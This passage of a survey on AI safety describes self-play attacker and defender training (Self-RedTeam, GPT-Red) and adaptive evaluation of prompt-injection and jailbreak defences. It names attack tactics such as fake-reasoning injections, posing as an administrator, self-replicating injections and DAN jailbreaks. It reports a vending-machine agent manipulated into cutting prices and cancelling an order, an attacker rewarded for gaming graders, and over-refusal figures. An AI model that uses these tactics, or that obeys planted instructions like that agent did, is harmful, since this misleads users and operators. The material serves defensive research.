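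False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose an attacker makes 100,000 attempts, of which 100 truly succeed, and the grader catches all of those but also flags 1% of the harmless replies. The grader will report 1,099 successes, and 999 of them will be false. Training the attacker on these grades makes the problem worse, because a false alarm earns the same reward as a real failure and the attacker will learn to produce whichever is easier.

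Using several graders helps. In the test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, three models voted on every apparent success. But models can make the same mistakes, so a person still has to read a random sample of the attacks graded as successes. They should also read a sample of the failures, since the attacker is less likely to repeat a successful attack that was wrongly graded as a failure.

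## Training attacker and defender language models against each other

Most of the attackers described so far trained against a fixed target. Researchers have also trained the attacker and defender in a single run, so that an attack stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it. Their designs differ in whether the two sides share one model, how many defenders the attacker faces, and whether one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

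### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues call their system Self-RedTeam, and they give its single model different instructions for attacking and defending. They applied the method to five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and a typical run took two to four hours on four graphics processors. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a seed prompt. Half of the seeds ask for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The others sound similar but are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
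2. The attacker reasons in private and then rewrites the seed. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request is for.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. It also reasons in private before it replies.
4. A classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
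5. Each role receives a reward, and the training algorithm updates the one set of weights for both.

The defender also receives many seeds unchanged, so that it practises on plain requests as well as disguised ones.

As a formula, the zero-sum contest between the two roles is:

min over *π*<sub>A</sub> of max over *π*<sub>D</sub> of E[ *r*(*a*, *d*) ]

Here *π*<sub>A</sub> and *π*<sub>D</sub> are the attacker's and defender's policies, *a* is the attacker's prompt, *d* is the defender's reply, *r* is the score and E is the average over many rounds.

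In practice the score has two parts. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of the total. If the first amount is 2 and the second is 1, the possible results are:

| Prompt | Reply | Harm part | Refusal part | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
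|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The harmless prompts are there to prevent over-refusal. If every prompt were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum of 3 by refusing everything. When half the prompts are harmless, that strategy earns an average of 2, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart earns 3.

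The attacker earns a further reward for keeping harmful seed prompts harmful and harmless ones harmless when it rewrites them. Without this reward, it could change the mix of harmful and harmless prompts that the defender sees. Both roles also earn a reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their answers.

Because the two roles have opposite rewards, an update that helps one could cancel an update that helps the other. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each reward only with other rewards for the same role, which they found important for good results. They also mix in ordinary training on the original model's own answers. Without it, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model became much worse at general conversation, with a win rate of 21% instead of 38% against a stronger model on a standard test.

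### Gains over training one side

To measure how self-play affected the attacks, Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic, describing the request in milder terms, made up 29.8%. Its mix of tactics was as varied as an even split among 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse on a separate measure of how much they differed in meaning.

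Private reasoning contributed to this variety. When the researchers removed it, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all.

The table compares the defender with a model that learns from a fixed collection of attacks. It shows the share of test attacks that worked, with one attempt at each, and the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered. Both trained versions had the extra conversation training.

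| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | HarmBench attacks that worked | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| | Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| | Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Original model | 67.5% | 25.9% | 98.4% |
| | Fixed attacks | 25.9% | 13.7% | 94.1% |
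| | Self-play | 21.4% | 14.4% | 93.6% |

On WildJailbreak, self-play did better than training on fixed attacks for both models, but the seed prompts came from the same collection. On HarmBench, a separate test, self-play did better for Qwen and slightly worse for Llama. The attacker's rewritten prompts also gave the self-play defender 50% more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

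The defenders also improved against attackers that adapt. PAIR, a program that revises its attack after each reply, succeeded on 10.8% of test cases against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, succeeded on 66%, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only one message per round, so its defender never trained against multi-turn attacks.

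### What equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. They assume that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores at least 0, and a refusal always counts as safe. The proof supposes that an equilibrium defender replies unsafely to some prompt, P, and finds a contradiction:

1. The attacker could send P every time. The average score would then be −1, the lowest possible.
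2. At equilibrium, the attacker cannot gain by changing its strategy, so the average score must already be −1.
3. The defender could then refuse every prompt and raise the average to at least 0.
4. At equilibrium, the defender cannot gain by changing its strategy either. This contradicts step 3, so P cannot exist.

The argument requires only that the attacker be able to send P, so the result covers even prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium.

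This proof assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. With random replies, the same steps show only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. If a good reply scores 1, a defender that replied unsafely to P 40% of the time would average 0.2 on P, which is still above 0.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful model, since a defender that refuses everything satisfies it. Liu and colleagues therefore require the defender to answer harmless prompts, but this rules out the blanket refusal in step 3. The proof then needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one. That works only if the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

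The theorem's result also depends on the reward values. In the table above, every harmful answer has a negative total reward. If the two amounts were equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt would score 0, and the theorem would no longer rule it out.

Even with suitable rewards, the theorem applies only to safety as the grader measures it. If the classifier mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, a defender at equilibrium may still give that reply. To test whether their model had only learned to score well with one classifier, Liu and colleagues trained with a different one, and the model still improved when the original classifier graded it. The model also improved under other graders in the tests with adaptive attacks. The gains are therefore unlikely to come only from one classifier's mistakes.

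Step 1 also requires the attacker to be able to send any prompt. The real attacker rewrites the seed it receives, and it loses reward if its writing differs too much from the original model's. It might never find an attack in an unusual language or code, and it cannot hold a conversation.

Finally, training may never reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's replies to its own attacker became almost entirely harmless, yet more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on the larger Qwen model. Sharing weights adds another difficulty, because an equilibrium depends on what each side could gain by changing alone, and updating a shared model changes both. The theorem is a good reason to train both sides together, but it doesn't prove that the trained model is safe.

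### Separate models with different rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using the same model as attacker and defender, and to the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is an unsafe defender. Sharing a model can also weaken the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' runs, Llama refused to write 25% of the sampled attacks because its safety training carried over into the attacking role, though the Qwen models almost never refused.

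The objection to zero-sum rewards is that they can reward the attacker as much for causing useless replies as for causing harmful ones. Suppose the defender scores 1 for turning a harmful request into safe, related help and 0 for anything else. If the attacker gets the negative of that score, it does as well by making the defender write gibberish as by getting real harmful advice. Gibberish may be much easier to cause, and learning to avoid it doesn't make the defender safer.

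Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat a prompt as the wrong kind. On a harmful request, the attacker scores when the defender complies, and on a harmless one it scores when the defender avoids answering. For a harmful request, the two designs compare as follows:

| Reply | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related help | 1 | −1 | 0 |
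| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problem is smaller in Self-RedTeam. In the earlier example, the attacker gains 3 points when a harmful prompt gets a harmful answer and loses 3 when it gets a refusal. If the classifier labels gibberish as a harmless answer, the attacker loses only 1 point for causing it, so it still has some reason to do so when it can't get a harmful answer. The new design removes that reason, but the theorem no longer applies, because step 2 of the proof relies on the attacker's gain being the defender's loss.

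They also changed the grading. Language models are poor at giving a single reply a consistent score but better at saying which of two replies is preferable. The defender therefore writes two replies to each attack, the attacker writes two attacks for each seed, and a grader picks the better of each pair. Training then lowers this loss:

loss = −log *σ*( *β* [ log(*p*(*w*)/*p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*)/*p*₀(*l*)) ] )

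Here *w* is the winning text, *l* is the losing one, and *p* and *p*₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give a text. *σ*(*x*) is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), and *β*, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the starting model. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss falls to 0.626.

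Finally, the models that write the attacks and replies during training use a running average of recent weights, so each side changes more smoothly. Paulus and colleagues tested these choices on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The figures are the share of test prompts that drew a harmful reply. They aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table, because a different model graded the replies. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without restrictions.

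| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| Separate models and new rewards, trained on single scores with a standard algorithm | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method, but the attacker does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full method, but the grader scores replies singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
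| Full method, but without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but less than comparing replies in pairs or averaging the weights did. A team whose defender isn't improving should therefore check its grader and the stability of its training before trying to improve the attacker further.

None of these comparisons changes only the zero-sum reward, so we can't tell from the table how much it matters. The full method also took far more computation than Self-RedTeam, up to 48 hours on 16 processors of the type Liu and colleagues used.

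The method defended well against adaptive attacks written in readable text. One such attack, PAIR, succeeded on 7.2% of test cases against the Qwen defender, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. A gradient attack, which produces unreadable text, succeeded slightly more often against the Qwen defender (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). The defender had been trained only against readable attacks.

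Over-refusal also increased. The Qwen defender answered 94.4% of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, down from 100% for the original model. A Llama defender answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%. Another Llama defender, which the researchers trained themselves using Self-RedTeam, answered 72.8%.

### GPT-Red's seven steps

GPT-Red applies the same idea to agents on a much larger scale. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The paper calls this the largest published safety training run of its kind. The attacker started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and mainly learned prompt injection. Its opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models.

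Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task for an agent, with a conversation and a set of files, and chooses a defender.
2. It picks a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker. For example, a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting, and the attacker may rewrite one calendar entry to make the agent send private data elsewhere.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the system discards the test runs.
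4. Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on from that point.
6. It calculates each side's reward. The attacker needs the agent to carry out the harmful goal, and the defender needs to resist and finish the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric because both sides can fail. For example, the calendar entry may confuse the agent so badly that it neither leaks data nor arranges the meeting. For simpler tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, a program can check who won, and the rewards are often symmetric.

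OpenAI could build many such tasks because it already had thousands of ordinary tasks for training agents to browse, write code and handle email. The researchers converted the ordinary tasks by letting the attacker edit something the agent would read.

### Limits on the attacker

The attacker may change either one tool result, such as a web page or an email, or a small set of ordinary files. It can't change how the agent's tools work or edit files that contain the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also limit the length of the attack or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. If the attack is an image that replaces a real document, the image must keep the facts the agent needs for its task.

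For jailbreaks, the system rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a translation, because the answer would give a criminal nothing new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

These rules stop the attacker from earning rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out. GPT-Red still has more information than an outsider would. Like OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser, it can often see everything the defender did in a test run, and often how probable the defender's words were.

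### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered strategy collapse. Using more defenders can prevent this. For example, suppose there are three attacks and three defenders, and each defender resists a different attack but falls for the other two. An attacker that always uses the same attack wins two thirds of the time. An attacker that first tests which attack a defender resists can win every time, so it does better by keeping all three attacks and learning to choose between them.

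Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each opponent. The league that trained AlphaStar used varied opponents to keep agents from adapting too narrowly to one.

Attackers from different stages of a training run were also tested against defenders from different stages, to check whether training was going in cycles, as play can in rock-paper-scissors. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all the defenders, including the old ones, so the attackers had not forgotten how to beat earlier opponents.

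### Against fixed attackers and people

The clearest evidence for training both sides comes from a smaller experiment on direct prompt injections, which are messages to a model that try to override higher-priority instructions. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model prompted to write attacks, the same model with the ability to test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned during self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were good at beating that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to collapse onto one strategy.

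OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the hidden-instruction contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Part of the lead comes from being able to test drafts. GPT-5.5, with no special training, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it had a tool for testing and revising its attacks. GPT-Red did better still with the same tool, and the difference between the two models is the best measure of what GPT-Red's training added.

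The result covers a fixed set of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never generate.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this partly by posing as a trusted administrator.

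In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the hard ones.

### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI used attacks from the finished GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained the model on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept some whole sets of tasks out of training, including all the coding tasks.

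| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New GPT-Red attacks on the contest scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts worked |
| Strongest held-out attacks and held-out kinds of task | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Fake reasoning, a hard class of direct attack | The model resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% worked |
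| People's attacks from the original contest | None worked |

The attack success rate below 4% is impressive because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, and neither model had trained on those scenarios. But this rate is a share of attempts, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's success in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. The test also left out the safeguards a finished product adds around the model, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

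The stronger held-out attacks still exposed serious weaknesses. In the worst of those tests, nearly half of the attacks worked. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model, compared with fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6.

Fake-reasoning attacks imitate the format of the model's private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the planted text for a conclusion it has already reached. An early version of GPT-Red discovered them, and other researchers found them independently. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so the rise from 5.2% to 95.9% doesn't show how much GPT-Red helped. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2, and each new model also had better general training. The smaller experiment with fixed and learning attackers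 is therefore better evidence that self-play itself helps.

The last row of the table is the least informative, because it uses old attacks that people wrote for other models. OpenAI says it also checked for over-refusal and found that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

### What GPT-Red lacks, and why OpenAI kept it

Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. According to The Next Web, it is weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and human testers still catch things it misses.

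OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, because anyone who had it could use it against real agents. OpenAI can withhold the attacker because it is a separate model from the defender. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles, so releasing the defender also releases the attacker. Liu and colleagues suggest extra filters and restricted downloads to reduce the risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also found prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In simulations, agents that read such an injection copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models to resist such attacks.

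### Choosing a design

A team with little computing power can start with one model for both roles, as long as the team checks how often the model refuses to attack. Separate models are better if the team plans to release the defender or needs an attacker it can use on other systems.

The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker needs more than one opponent to keep using several tactics. Self-RedTeam's attacker faced only its own model and still used several. GPT-Red's early attackers collapsed against a single defender, and so did the single attacker-defender pairs that Pahwa and colleagues trained. A team can start with one opponent, track how many tactics the attacker uses, and add opponents if that number falls.

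Asymmetric rewards suit agents better, because an agent that ignores an attack but fails to do its job has not succeeded. A symmetric reward is simpler for a task with a clear winner, such as protecting a secret, and leaves fewer rules for either side to exploit.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Needs memory for only one model | The attacker may refuse to attack, and the released model can write attacks |
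| Separate models | The team can keep the attacker private and start it without safety training | Needs more memory and computation |
| One opponent | Cheap and simple to run | The attacker may collapse onto one strategy |
| Many opponents | The attacker learns to find each defender's weaknesses | The team has to run and maintain every defender |
| Symmetric rewards | One score serves both sides, and the equilibrium theorem can apply | The attacker may profit from useless replies |
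| Asymmetric rewards | The defender must resist the attack and also do its job | The theorem does not carry over, and the team has two sets of rewards to check |

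## Testing whether the defender has really improved

A defender that trains against an attacker usually gets better at resisting that attacker. To test whether it resists others, a team needs attacks that the defender didn't train on and that are designed to beat this particular defender. The team also must measure how much usefulness the defender lost and check whether the grader's verdicts are right.

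### A test procedure

The steps below compare the defender before and after training:

1. Before training starts, write down the threat model, what counts as a success and how many attempts the attacker gets at each test case.
2. Keep some attacks, some whole tasks and at least one whole attacker out of training. New attacks show whether the defender has only memorised wording. New tasks show whether, for example, a defender trained on email also resists instructions hidden in code. A new attacker may use methods that the training attacker never tried.
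3. Tell the new attacker how the defence works, and let it revise its attacks against the old and new versions separately.
4. Report the share of test cases broken after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts. As a baseline, send the same requests equally often without any attack.
5. Give both versions ordinary tasks and harmless requests that resemble attacks, and count the failures and refusals.
6. Have people read complete transcripts from a random sample of rounds, including rounds that the grader scored as failed attacks.

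The attacker has to search for attacks against each version separately, because replaying old attacks makes the new version look stronger than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, and each version is vulnerable to its own random 100. Of the 100 attacks that beat the old version, only about ten will beat the new one. If those 100 were replayed, the success rate would appear to fall from 100% to 10%, even though the two versions are equally weak.

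An attacker that finds nothing may not be working, so the team should check that it can beat an undefended model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, reports running a program that optimises prompt injections against the defended system. The program never got a signal indicating which attacks were better than others, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

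### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. Their attackers all repeat one cycle: propose some attacks, score them, select the best and use those to propose more. They used four families:

- Gradient attacks, which they tried on only one defence because these attacks are still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the attacker revised each attack over five rounds, in 32 separate sessions per test case, and updated its weights between sessions.
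- Search, in which a language model rewrote promising attacks from a varied pool, with up to 800 queries per test case.
- People, more than 500 of whom entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds an optimised safety prompt | Above 95% |
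| Training on known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign) | Teaches the model to resist a prepared set of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor) | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% against PIGuard, 90% or more against the others |
| Hidden checks (Data Sentinel, MELON) | A secret test shows whether outside text has changed what the model does | Data Sentinel failed every time; MELON failed 76% of the time, or 95% once the attacker knew its design |

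The rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted instructions. Results from fixed attacks could be misleading even for a model with no added defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, fixed attacks never succeeded, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of test cases.

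The conditions favoured the attackers. They could often read about the defence, and some saw a filter's confidence score. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how few resources it would take, but most of the attacks needed few anyway. When the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

People and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. Many people together broke all 29, while a single run of the search broke 69%. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best broke 75% and the other two broke a smaller share than the search.

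Several defences also made the agent much less useful, which attack success rates alone don't measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its AgentDojo tasks with no defence and 39% with either the Protect AI or the PIGuard filter.

### Why training on fixed attacks failed

When a model is trained on a fixed list of attacks, the easiest way for it to handle them may be to learn what they look like. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually got past these defences by imitating instructions from a higher authority. Image classifiers trained against weak, fixed attacks had failed in the same way. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimises new attacks as it runs, and only against the kinds of attack it includes.

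*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also attributes the problem to a lack of variety in training attacks. It adds that many defences assess a piece of text on its own, without checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task.

Some later models train against attackers that learn, and they resist attacks much better. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's new attempts on the contest scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which Shade, an attacker from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Shade succeeded in 23 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 against Opus 5, when both models reasoned before answering and had no outside safeguards. However, Shade had optimised its attacks on earlier models before Anthropic ran them on Opus 5, so an attacker that trained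 on Opus 5 itself might do better.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give the strongest reply to the optimists in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They note that attacks from human contests now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. They then built an attacker from 16 agents, in eight pairs, that share notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts. The agents try to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

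When the attacking agents ran on older Gemini models, they broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they broke 13 within 150 queries and 34 within the full budget of 320. A team that had tested only with the older models would have reported no successful attacks. The attacker held out for the final test should therefore be at least as capable as the defender.

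Most of the actions in this test were harmless, and a model that obeys a harmless instruction might still refuse a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to separate a model's tendency to obey planted text from its knowledge of security. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. So the later results address much of the criticism of fixed training sets, but they don't show that the model can withstand every adaptive attacker.

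### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. For *K* attempts with a chance *p* each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% after ten attempts and 87% after 200.

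Real attempts are not independent, partly because some test cases are harder than others. Suppose half the cases have a 2% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half can't be broken at all. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have broken only about 43% of the cases. At the extreme, 1% of cases are broken on every attempt and the rest never are, so the share broken stays at 1% however long the attacker tries. Differences between cases always make the share broken lower than the formula gives.

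The table shows this for three Claude models. The figures come from Anthropic, VentureBeat and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). None of the results include outside safeguards.

| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
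| Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

An attacker that learns shifts the figure in the opposite direction. If Kurakin and colleagues' agents had kept up the pace of their first 150 queries against Gemini 4 Argon, they would have broken about 26 scenarios by query 320, but they broke 34. With only 100 scenarios, luck may explain part of that gap. Attackers can also use what they learn in one scenario in later ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when the agents started without any known strategies, but in only 5% when they could save each successful strategy for later scenarios.

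In real use, a developer may notice repeated attempts and block the account, which lowers the attacker's chances. But an attacker who has found one injection that works can put it on a public page that many agents will read, so the first success may lead to thousands more.

Extrapolating beyond the tested number of attempts is risky. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly as *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *α* depends on how many requests are very hard to break. If *α* is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) assumes a different distribution and reports that real results don't follow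 this kind of law so closely. A team should publish the curve it measured and state the largest number of attempts it tested.

### How grading rules change the result

Repeating each test also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, a model that never fails will still appear to fail at least once on about 39% of test cases after 100 independent attempts at each.

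Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, without a jailbreak. A grader that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases found a success on every request. A trained classifier found successes on 80% of them, and a language model following a written scoring guide found successes on 50%. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. With only one attempt per request, the grader using the scoring guide found no successes, so a jailbreak given 100 tries per request should be compared with a baseline given the same number.

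The choice of grader can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In the same study, translating requests into languages with little training text ranked best of eight attacks under the refusal-phrase rule, with a 96.0% success rate, but worst under the scoring guide, with 2.7%. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English. No single grader was always stricter than the others. An attack built on nested fiction had a success rate of zero when graded by the classifier and 37.3% when graded with the scoring guide.

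A larger test used HackAgent, an open-source attack program, to try 7,826 harmful requests on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes the current version, which adds a third model, Fable 5.1. The judges vote only on replies that another model flagged during the attacks.

Franco's June version used three judges and a majority vote. One judge agreed with 99% to 100% of the flags, so a reply needed only one more vote to count as a successful attack. The current version uses five judges from different companies and requires four votes. The strongest attack on Opus 4.8 grows and prunes a tree of prompts. Its success rate fell from 11.51% to 8.52% with the new panel, although the model and the number of requests stayed the same.

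Franco kept every vote, so the rules can be compared. The table shows the share of attack runs that succeeded, combining runs of that tree search with runs of a simpler attack that rewrites the request persuasively.

| Model | One vote required | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
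| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks safest regardless of how many judges must vote that a reply is harmful, but the least safe model is Opus 4.8 if one vote is enough and Fable 5.1 if three are needed. The figures for a unanimous vote depend heavily on one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which labeled 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, while the others labeled 58% to 67% harmful. Fable 5.1 was also tested against a different attacking model from the other two, so the exact difference between its results and theirs is uncertain.

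Refusals also complicate the comparison. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of the runs and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among runs that drew a reply, tree search broke the two models at nearly the same rate, 10.13% for Opus 4.8 and 9.74% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from declining to engage. Developers want models to decline harmful requests, so whether this is a weakness depends on how often the model also declines harmless ones. A test that uses only harmful requests can't measure that.

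The panel could remove false alarms but never saw replies that the first scorer had missed, so the true rates may be higher. In a small sample that Franco read, roughly a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal or a warning, and most of those went on to supply the harmful content, so people need to read replies to the end.

### What training can promise, and what limits can add

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it still expects repeated attacks and training to make injections harder and more expensive. Results since then support this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios.

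Zero successful attacks out of 129 is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce it. Willison (2026), the programmer who named prompt injection, is similarly cautious about a case in which 6,000 attempts failed. He accepts that training makes attacks much harder but thinks a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, so he advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

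Those who rely more on limits outside the model cite databases as a precedent. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers stopped this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so Narisetty and colleagues argue that the two must be separated outside the model.

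CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request before any outside text can influence them. It labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and ordinary code checks those labels before each action. It completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection in its threat model succeeded. Nasr and colleagues left systems like CaMeL out of their study because most of their attacks would certainly have failed. They caution that the approach suits only some tasks.

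Progent, a simpler system, checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions, and its designers report that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. But most of the evidence for these systems comes from fixed attacks, as it once did for the twelve defences. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security tools based on such limits, ran a small adaptive test of Progent on a weak model:

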